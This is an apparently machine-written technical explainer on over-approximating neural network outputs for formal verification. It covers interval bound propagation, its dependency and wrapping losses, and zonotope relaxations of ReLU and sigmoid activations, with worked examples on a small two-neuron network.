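# Enclosing the outputs of neural networks: boxes, zonotopes, Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and the choice of directions

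## What does it mean to enclose a network's outputs?

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system can reach from a set of starting points, whereas a simulation follows one starting point at a time. It plays a large part in model checking, which began in the early 1980s and automatically proves properties of discrete systems such as computer hardware. Researchers extended the idea to continuous systems in the 1990s. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) date the first tools that could handle nontrivial dynamics to the early 2000s.

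Enclosing a trained neural network's outputs means computing a region that provably contains every output the network can give for a chosen set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a little noise. If the region contains no forbidden output, the network is safe on all of those inputs, even though there are infinitely many.

The region must have a shape that a computer can store and push through the network. Four are common: axis-aligned boxes, zonotopes (symmetric polytopes made by adding line segments together), Taylor models (a polynomial plus an interval for the error) and polynomial zonotopes (zonotopes that can bend). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for verifying systems with neural network controllers, in which the tools used all four. Immrax used boxes and polytopes, JuliaReach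 used zonotopes and Taylor models, CROWN-Reach used linear bounds and Taylor models, and CORA used polynomial zonotopes. The choice matters because every shape includes some points that the network can never output, and some shapes include far more than others.

### The network and its image

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer i multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ and applies an activation function μ to each entry of the result:

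zᵢ = μ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where z₀ = x is the input.

The last layer often has no activation. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay constant during verification. Three activation functions are common in this field. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(t), rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Activations are what make enclosing the outputs difficult, because without them the network would be a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which turns a box of inputs into a zonotope exactly.

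The whole network computes a function f, and X is the set of inputs under study. The image f(X) is the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X.

For a small enough network one can find the image by hand. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂

The diagonals of the input square are the lines where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ changes sign. They cut the square into four quarters. The network is affine inside each quarter because each ReLU there either always outputs its input or always outputs zero.

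| Quarter of the input square | Active neurons | Output (y₁, y₂) | Piece of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | h₁ and h₂ | (2x₁, 2x₂) | the full triangle (0,0), (2,2), (2,−2) |
| Top | h₁ | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | the edge from (0,0) to (2,2) |
| Bottom | h₂ | (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) | the edge from (0,0) to (2,−2) |
| Left | none | (0, 0) | the corner (0,0) |

The right quarter of the inputs is a triangle with corners (0,0), (1,1) and (1,−1) and area 1. The network doubles lengths there, so it maps this triangle to the one with corners (0,0), (2,2) and (2,−2), which has area 4. The other three quarters land on two edges of the larger triangle, so that triangle is the exact image.

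### What an enclosure can prove

An enclosure, or over-approximation, is any set that contains the image. The appendix of *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) calls a computed set Y sound if the output of every input in X lies in Y, and complete if every point of Y is the output of some input in X. The exact image is both sound and complete. An enclosure is sound but usually not complete, because it also contains points that no input produces.

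A sound enclosure proves safety if it lies inside the set of safe outputs, because the image lies inside the enclosure. Testing can find an unsafe output, but however many inputs one tries, it may miss part of the image, so it can't prove that every output is safe.

Because an enclosure can contain points that the network never outputs, a failed proof doesn't show whether a claim is true or false. In the small network, the claim that y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 is true, because y₂ never exceeds y₁ on the triangle. Suppose a verifier encloses the triangle in the box where y₁ runs from 0 to 2 and y₂ from −2 to 2. The box contains the point (0, 2), which violates the claim, and the box alone doesn't show that no input produces that point. The claim that y₂ ≤ 1 is false, because the input (1, 1) gives the output (2, 2), and the same box fails to prove this claim too. The verifier should therefore return "unknown"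 for both claims.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) allows a verifier to return one of three results: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. The paper uses "sound" and "complete" to describe the verifier as well as the set. A sound verifier returns "holds" only when the property holds. A complete verifier never returns "unknown" or reports a violation that does not exist. An enclosure-based method needs further evidence to establish a violation, normally a concrete input whose output breaks the property.

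VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, assigns points to these outcomes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce an input that showed it.

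Even a correct proof applies only to the network as a function on real numbers. Deployed networks round their results in an order that depends on the hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the exact function need not hold for the deployed network.

### Why verifiers avoid the exact image

The table for the small network is already an exact method. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) does the same for a ReLU layer of any size. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, the method takes the inputs that produce that pattern and applies the affine map that holds for them. The layer's output set is the union of the results. A layer of n neurons has 2^n patterns, and the output set of a whole network with v ReLU neurons can consist of up to 2^v convex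 pieces (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*).

Two neurons gave four pieces, three of which turned out to be redundant. The networks of ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so they could give up to 2^300 pieces, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Real cases stay far below this limit because only unstable neurons, those whose input can be negative or positive over X, cause a split. Storing the pieces more efficiently also helps. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, though the method still gives up exactness on some of them to keep the set manageable. Even so, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.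 For sigmoid and tanh networks, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) ties the existence of an algorithm that always decides the verification question to a problem of Tarski's that was open at the time.

### One pass or many

Kochdumper and colleagues divide verification problems into two groups. In open-loop verification, the network runs once. The typical case is the robustness of an image classifier, which outputs one score per label. The input set is a box around the original image, in which each pixel value can change by at most ε. The property to verify is that the correct label scores higher than every other label for all images in the box.

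In closed-loop verification, the network controls a system, so each output affects the next input. Sasaki and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a cruise controller has to keep its distance from the car in front. The rear car starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The lead car then brakes, and the verifier has to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. The network issues a new acceleration command every 0.1 seconds, so the proof has to cover 50 passes through the network.

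In each pass, the verifier starts from a set that contains all the states the cars may be in and encloses the image of that set under the network, which gives the possible commands. It combines states and commands, moves them forward through the equations of motion to the next control instant, and starts again from the set it has reached. Safety depends on the states at all times, so the union of these sets must not intersect the unsafe region.

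An open-loop proof may need only a few numbers from the enclosure, such as the smallest margin between the correct label and its nearest rival. A closed-loop proof needs an explicit set at every step, because that set is the input to the next one. Any extra points in the set also go back into the network, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that passing a box from step to step can produce a coarse over-approximation.

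### Support functions and Minkowski sums

Two pieces of set arithmetic come up with every shape. The support function of a set S gives, for any direction ℓ, the largest value that S reaches along it:

ρ(ℓ) = the maximum of ℓ·s over all points s in S.

For the triangle, the support function in the direction (1, 0) is 2, because the largest value of y₁ is 2. It is 0 in the direction (−1, 0), and 2 in both (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each value fixes a line that touches the triangle, and the four lines bound the box from the earlier example, with y₁ between 0 and 2 and y₂ between −2 and 2. Other directions give other polytopes. For example, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the support function is 2, 0 and 0, give the triangle itself.

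Many safety properties are statements about a support function. A condition a·y ≤ b holds for every output exactly when ρ(a) ≤ b, so a sound upper bound on ρ(a) that is at most b proves it. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) verifies linear safety conditions this way, by computing one bound for each. Classifier robustness has the same form, since "label 3 scores higher than label 5" is a condition on y₅ − y₃.

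The Minkowski sum of two sets, written S₁ ⊕ S₂, contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second. Verifiers use it mainly to account for approximation error. Kochdumper and colleagues, for example, replace each activation function with a polynomial, compute an interval that contains the error, and add that interval to the result. The sum ignores any dependence between the quantities that the two sets describe. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a controller outputs u = −x. Then x + u is always 0, but the Minkowski sum of the two ranges runs from −2 to 2, a valid enclosure that is far too large. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) rewrite the controlled system as one larger network, partly to avoid such a sum.

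### Where the excess comes from and how to measure it

Entesari and Fazlyab also name the two sources of excess. Shape mismatch error comes from the choice of shape alone. The smallest axis-aligned box around the triangle has area 8, twice that of the image. More computation cannot reduce this error, so the only remedy is to use another shape or turn the same shape in another direction.

Propagation error comes from the relaxations used to propagate the set through the network. In the small network, the input t = x₁ + x₂ of the first neuron ranges from −2 to 2. A common relaxation replaces the graph of ReLU over that interval with the triangle between the graph and the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). At t = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1. Tighter relaxations reduce this error, as does splitting the input set into pieces and enclosing the image of each.

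In practice, each of the two errors increases the other. A method that refits its shape after every layer introduces a mismatch each time, so the next relaxation has to cover a wider interval than the true values span.

Researchers measure tightness in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. The simplest measure is the width of the enclosure along each output, which for the tightest box around the triangle is 2 and 4. These widths don't fully describe the shape, since the triangle has the same widths as its box but a smaller volume. The volume of the true image is seldom known, so experimenters often divide the volume of the enclosure by that of a region fitted around sampled outputs. If that region is a box, the samples will usually miss the extremes, which makes the divisor a little too small and the ratio a little too high. Volume ratios also grow with dimension. An enclosure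 10% too wide in each of ten output dimensions has about 2.6 times the right volume, so the ratio can make small excesses in width look large. If the image is flat, its volume is zero and the ratio is meaningless.

The third measure is whether the enclosure proves the property, and how long that takes. Kochdumper and colleagues compare tools this way, reporting the seconds each one needed or that it failed. This measure comes closest to what a user wants to know, but the result depends heavily on the property. For example, the box of area 8 could not prove that y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1, but it proves that y₁ ≤ 3 as well as the exact triangle would.

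## What does a box lose?

A box takes the least computation of the four shapes because it needs only a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Interval bound propagation, the standard way to push a box through a network, computes these two bounds for every neuron, layer by layer.

### Interval bound propagation

Each layer takes two steps, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out as follows. For the weight matrix W and bias b, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each coordinate:

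μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Each input can move up or down by its radius, so in the worst case every input pushes the neuron's value in the same direction, whatever the sign of its weight.

The second step is the activation. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so the verifier gets the new bounds by applying the function to the lower end μ′ − r′ and the upper end μ′ + r′. Each layer needs one matrix product for the centre and one for the radius, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. The method's speed makes it popular for training networks that are easy to verify.

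For a single neuron, a box can give the exact range of outputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The sum lies between 0.3 and 1.5, so the output lies between about 0.57 and 0.82. The output reaches both bounds, at the inputs (0, 0.6) and (1, 1).

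The small network from the previous section does worse:

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁, x₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] |
| Before the ReLUs | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] |
| After the ReLUs | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | [0, 2] × [0, 2] |
| Outputs y₁, y₂ | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | [0, 4] × [−2, 2] |

The final box has area 16, compared with 8 for the tightest box and 4 for the image. Shape mismatch accounts for the increase from 4 to 8, and propagation error for the increase from 8 to 16.

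Because of the propagation error, the computed box allows y₁ to reach 4, so we cannot use it to prove that y₁ ≤ 3, although the tightest box would be enough.

Gowal and colleagues recover some of the loss by merging the last weight matrix with the property. The claim y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 concerns the difference y₂ − y₁, which equals −2h₂. Since h₂ is at least 0, the difference is at most 0. The hidden layer's box is therefore enough to prove the claim, although even the tightest output box is not.

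### The dependency problem

Every interval after the ReLUs in the table is exact, since h₁ and h₂ each take all values from 0 to 2. The error comes from combining the intervals into a box, which cannot represent the dependence between h₁ and h₂. The box contains the point (2, 2), but h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, because a change in x₂ that raises one neuron lowers the other.

The dependency problem arises because interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as if it could vary on its own. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the true result is 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

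The loss depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that both compute 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation returns [0, 1.5] for one and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

Splitting the input set can tighten the output bounds if the cut is along the right coordinate. In the small network, cutting the range of x₁ in half does not help, because the half with positive x₁ still gives y₁ an upper bound of 4. Cutting the range of x₂ into k equal pieces lowers that bound to 2 + 2/k, so two pieces give 3 and ten give 2.2. But the number of pieces grows quickly with dimension, and cutting each of ten coordinates in half makes 1,024 boxes.

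### The wrapping effect

The second source of loss is geometric. Suppose a layer turns a square by 45 degrees. The result is a diamond, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is a square with sides √2 times as long and twice the area. If the next layer turns that box by 45 degrees, enclosing the result in a new box doubles the area again. After ten such layers, the box has 1,024 times the area of the original square.

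The true set never grows. Ten turns of 45 degrees add up to one and a quarter full turns, which map the original square onto itself, so the tightest box at the end is the original square. All of the excess is propagation error, and this growth from repeated boxing is called the wrapping effect. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that a linear map generally does not turn a box into another box, so users of boxes often have to split them.

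The small network has the same problem because its last layer rotates the hidden square [0, 2] × [0, 2] by 45 degrees, as well as reflecting and stretching it. The smallest box around the resulting shape has twice the shape's area.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for the loss in networks without activations. If every input has radius ε, the two radii are:

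tightest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

layer-by-layer box: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

Here ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The tightest box is computed by multiplying the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel before the absolute value removes their signs. Layer-by-layer propagation takes absolute values at each layer, before these contributions can cancel. For example, without its ReLUs, the small network would give y₁ = 2x₁, because x₂ reaches y₁ along two paths with weights 1 and −1. Interval bound propagation adds the magnitudes of these weights instead of cancelling them, and returns a radius of 4 instead of 2.

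For two layers, the radii agree for every input box exactly when, for each input and output, all nonzero products of weights along the paths connecting them have the same sign. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but it is strict. When all the weights are nonzero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d product can be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Randomly initialised networks are far from satisfying the condition. Mao and colleagues proved for the same kind of network that the ratio of the tightest radius to the computed one falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

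For classifier robustness, the box shape itself need not lose any information that matters. Mao and colleagues show that the tightest box around the score differences (each rival label's score minus the correct label's) determines exactly whether a classifier is robust. In their small two-layer example, the largest true difference is −0.3, so the classifier is robust, but interval bound propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6 and therefore cannot prove it.

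The tightest box is hard to find. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. For networks whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 when estimating both ends of the output range. Always answering 1/2 for both ends already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

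### What can intervals prove in principle?

So far the network has been fixed. If one may choose the network, intervals can do much better. Baader and colleagues proved the following theorem. Let f be a continuous function with real values on a closed and bounded set Γ of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

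where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that bound propagation computes for n. If B is a single point, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each. The subnetwork outputs 1 where f is clearly above the slice and 0 where f is clearly below it. Its last ReLUs clip its interval to [0, 1], so each slice adds an error of at most δ/2. For any box, at most four slices add an error, two at each end of the network's output interval, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

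The interval is sound for the network n, but not for f. In one of the paper's examples, f(x) = −x³ + 3x ranges from −2 to 2 on the interval [−1, 1], but the interval computed for the network is [−2, 1.2]. The upper endpoints differ by 0.8, which is within the chosen δ of 1.6.

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to every activation that can be used to build a nondecreasing function that levels off at a different value in each direction. Sigmoid and tanh are already such functions, and ReLU can be used to build one, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Their construction grows exponentially with the size of the domain, and their hardness result implies that no efficient construction exists.

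Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a seemingly contrary result about the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled −1, 1 and −1. A classifier is correct at a point if its output has the same sign as the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so we can require the correct sign everywhere within a radius ε of each point, for any ε below 1. There is no feed-forward ReLU network, however large, for which interval bound propagation can prove this for every such ε.

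A network that meets the requirement is continuous, so it must output 0 at both −1 and 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, some box strictly inside the span of those inputs has a computed interval that contains that output. (If the inputs agree in some coordinate, the box may keep that coordinate fixed.) Here the box is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, and its computed bounds include 0. The interval proof therefore fails for any ε below 1 that is large enough to cover [a, b].

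An example shows why the two theorems do not conflict. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three points correctly for every ε below 1, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −ε and ε, the true outputs range from 1 − ε to 1. Interval bound propagation gives both ReLUs the range [0, ε] and returns [1 − 2ε, 1], which proves the label only when ε is below 1/2.

By the approximation theorem, another network can bring the computed bounds within δ of the true ones. Any δ smaller than 1 − ε is enough to prove the labels at radius ε, so a radius of 0.9 needs a δ below 0.1, and a radius of 0.99 needs one below 0.01. Each radius below 1 therefore has a network that works, but no single network works for all of them.

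Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The best certified accuracy was about 60% at the time, while the best ordinary accuracy was over 95%. Their explanation looks incomplete, because the theorem applies only when regions with opposite labels come arbitrarily close together. It does not rule out a network that only has to handle regions with a gap between them.

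A second theorem in the paper does apply to separated regions, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each point. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, intervals cannot prove the labels of ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points for any such network, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many. One hidden layer is enough for ordinary approximation, so the need for more layers comes from requiring an interval proof.

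*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable has a network with exact interval bounds. The proof builds the function from ramps that rise from 0 to a fixed height and then stay flat. All the ramps reach their lowest values at the left end of an interval and their highest at the right end, so adding their bounds loses nothing. This argument fails for |x|, which falls and then rises. In two dimensions, even the larger of x and y has no network with exact interval bounds.

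Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any target function, rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds are exact on every box in [−1, 1]^d. The target function need not be continuous. The three-point argument does not apply here because it relies on continuity, and a computer has only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1.

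These theorems concern which networks exist. A verifier normally has to work with the network it is given, and the bounds for that network may be as loose as in the ten rotations.

### Using derivatives and monotonicity

One can also improve the interval method itself. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, present a toolbox that offers ordinary interval arithmetic and two alternatives based on derivatives. The simpler alternative picks a point c in the box X, computes a matrix of intervals J that contains every partial derivative of f over the box, and uses

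f(X) ⊆ f(c) + J (X − c)

For x − x, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so the formula returns exactly 0. It also returns 0 for x + u in the earlier example of a controller with u = −x, because the slopes cancel before the width of the box enters the calculation.

Ordinary interval arithmetic sometimes gives a tighter enclosure than the derivative formula. Harapanahalli and colleagues tested (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic returned the exact range, [0, 0.04], while the derivative formula returned [−0.08, 0.08]. The toolbox's third method, which narrows some of the derivative intervals by changing one variable at a time and holding the later ones at c, returned [−0.06, 0.06]. Since all three enclosures are sound, a verifier can compute several and intersect them.

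Mixed-monotone methods separate how an input raises the output of a function f from how it lowers it. They use a decomposition function d(x, z) that never decreases when x grows, never increases when z grows, and equals f(x) when z = x. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, all outputs lie between d(a, b) and d(b, a).

The width of the interval depends on how the function is written as a difference of two nondecreasing functions. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) consider f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, whose outputs run from 0 to 1. Writing f as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the interval [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. No such difference gives a narrower interval for f, because the width is at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, which sum to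 2.

Fingerhut and colleagues build networks as the difference of two nondecreasing subnetworks, so evaluating both at two corners of the input box gives the enclosure. On eight-layer networks with one input, the enclosure was about 5% wider than the sampled range of outputs, compared with 44% for zonotopes and 26% for CROWN, which encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. But in a comparison with ordinary two-layer networks, the enclosures of the new networks were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotope enclosures of the ordinary networks were only 8% wider than it. Interval bound propagation gives the same bounds on the new networks, though about ten times more slowly, so the tightness comes from the network's design and training.

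For systems that evolve continuously in time, immrax uses the same idea in an embedding system, a larger system whose state is the lower and upper bounds of the box. To find how fast a lower bound should move, it uses only the face of the box where that coordinate equals its lower bound, because a trajectory leaving the box past that bound must cross that face.

Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x and starts between −1 and 1. The rate is initially 1 at the lower face of the box and −1 at the upper face, so the box shrinks. After one unit of time, it matches the exact range of x, about ±0.37. Interval arithmetic with many small time steps of length h, each computed as x − hx, treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so the bounds grow to about ±2.72.

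The embedding is also fast enough to combine with splitting. Harapanahalli and colleagues cut the starting set of a vehicle steered by a neural network into 1,296 boxes and enclosed all the motions starting from them in 1.13 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 67.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their 2024 version does not account for rounding errors, so its bounds are not strictly sound.

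The wrapping effect remains, though. Suppose a square of states turns steadily about its centre, with x₁ changing at the rate −x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁. The lower x₁ face of the enclosing box moves outward at a rate equal to the largest x₂ in the box, and the other faces move outward at the same rate. After a quarter turn, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 4.8 times as wide in each direction.

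## How does a zonotope track dependence?

A zonotope records how the coordinates move together, unlike the box around the turning square. Each coordinate is a linear expression in a shared list of factors, and each factor can take any value between −1 and 1. When a factor changes, all the coordinates that contain it change together.

### Centre, generators and factors

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, its generators:

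Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, where each factor αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, three a hexagon and four an octagon, as long as no two are parallel. Every zonotope is convex. It is also symmetric about its centre, because flipping the signs of all the factors gives the opposite point.

A short list of generators can describe a complicated polytope. Twenty generators in five dimensions require storing 100 numbers, plus five for the centre, and the resulting zonotope can have 9,690 facets.

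To push a zonotope through an affine map, a verifier applies the map to the centre and multiplies each generator by the matrix:

W(c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wg₁) + … + α_p(Wg_p)

The result is exact, and the factors stay the same. Ten turns of 45 degrees therefore return the original square, and the small network without its ReLUs gives exactly y₁ = 2x₁.

The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is exact too. Its centre is the sum of the two centres, and its generators are those of both zonotopes, each with its own factor. For quantities that depend on each other, such as x and u = −x in the earlier controller, the verifier adds the coefficients of the shared factor instead, which gives x + u = 0. So the verifier has to store which factor belongs to which generator, as well as the shape of the set.

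The support function also has a simple formula. In a direction ℓ, each factor adds the most when it takes the sign of ℓ·gᵢ, so

ρ(ℓ) = ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·g_p|

Replacing the plus signs before the absolute values with minus signs gives the smallest value of ℓ·z over the zonotope. When ℓ points along a coordinate axis, the two formulas give the exact range of one neuron's input over the zonotope. This range must be known before the verifier can handle the activation.

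### Relaxing a ReLU

Let a neuron's input t have range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves t unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. A zonotope represents the result exactly in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU then folds the set, and a zonotope generally cannot represent the folded set exactly.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph of ReLU over [l, u] in a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u and two parallel edges of slope λ. To find the best slope between 0 and 1, look at the difference ReLU(t) − λt. It is lowest at t = 0, where it equals 0. It rises to −λl at the left end and to (1 − λ)u at the right end, and the parallelogram has to be as tall as the larger of these two values. A steeper slope raises the value on the left and lowers the value on the right, so the height is smallest when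 they are equal:

λ = u/(u − l)

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Half of it goes into the offset μ, and the error can be up to μ in either direction:

ReLU(t) = λt + μ + μβ, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and β between −1 and 1

Since l is negative, μ is positive. Kochdumper and colleagues restate this relaxation with the lower and upper error bounds swapped, so anyone who copies their formulas has to swap the bounds back.

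The term λt keeps all the old factors and scales their coefficients by λ. The term μβ adds a new generator along the neuron's own axis, because the error affects only this neuron. In the real network, t determines β completely, but in the zonotope β varies independently of t, so some of the dependence is lost.

The parallelogram has area −ul, exactly twice that of the triangle relaxation, which star sets can represent.

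### The small network again

In the small network, the inputs x₁ and x₂ already lie between −1 and 1, so they can serve as the first two factors. Both hidden neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

h₁ = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½ + ½β₁

h₂ = ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½ + ½β₂

Adding and subtracting gives the outputs:

y₁ = 1 + x₁ + ½β₁ + ½β₂

y₂ = x₂ + ½β₁ − ½β₂

The output zonotope has centre (1, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The last two are the error generators, which the output weights turned by 45 degrees from the axes of h₁ and h₂. The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of |det(gᵢ, gⱼ)| over all pairs of generators, which here is 4 × 3.5 = 14.

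The zonotope puts y₁ between −1 and 3, whereas interval bound propagation gave 0 to 4. The upper bound is tighter because the two contributions of x₂ to y₁ cancel. The lower bound is looser because the parallelogram extends below zero. At t = −2, it allows outputs from −1 to 0, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Neither enclosure contains the other, because the point (4, 0) is only in the box and (−1, 0) is only in the zonotope.

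Their intersection is a hexagon of area 11 in which y₁ runs from 0 to 3. The hexagon is not symmetric about any point, so it is not a zonotope. A verifier can check a property on it, but needs another representation, such as a constrained zonotope, to pass it to the next layer.

Other slopes are also sound. With λ = 0, the parallelogram becomes the rectangle between 0 and u, and the hidden set is the box [0, 2] × [0, 2]. The output weights turn this box into a diamond with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (2, −2). Its area is only 8, although each neuron's relaxation is twice as large as before. No zonotope around the triangle can be smaller, because a symmetric convex shape that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area.

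| Enclosure | Range of y₁ | Area | Proves y₁ ≤ 3 | Proves y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 4] | 16 | yes for the tightest box only | no |
| Zonotope with slope ½ | [−1, 3] | 14 | yes | no |
| Box and slope-½ zonotope intersected | [0, 3] | 11 | yes | no |
| Zonotope with slope 0 | [0, 4] | 8 | no | yes |
| Both zonotopes intersected | [0, 3] | 7 | yes | yes |
| Exact image | [0, 2] | 4 | yes | yes |

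Choosing the smallest parallelogram for each neuron therefore doesn't guarantee the smallest output set. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but rule it out because it would take too much computation and can't be done one neuron at a time. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes more generally that richer shapes allow more relaxations, none of which is always better than the others, and that it is hard to predict which will work well in practice.

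A smaller input set helps by making neurons stable. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through y₁ for inputs between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then never negative, so only the second neuron adds a generator. The formulas give the range [0, 2.5], and the true range is [0, 2]. (The paper prints [0, 3] because it uses an error of 0.5 for the second neuron, where the formula gives 0.25.)

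### Sigmoid and tanh

For sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues use the smaller of the slopes at the two ends of the interval. Writing f for the activation function:

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u))

μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))

μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))

f(t) = λt + μ₁ + μ₂β, with β between −1 and 1

The slope of an S-shaped function first rises and then falls, so over any interval it is smallest at one of the ends. The slope of f is therefore at least λ everywhere in [l, u], so f(t) − λt never decreases. Its lowest value is at l and its highest is at u. The offset μ₁ is the midpoint of these two values, and μ₂ is half the distance between them.

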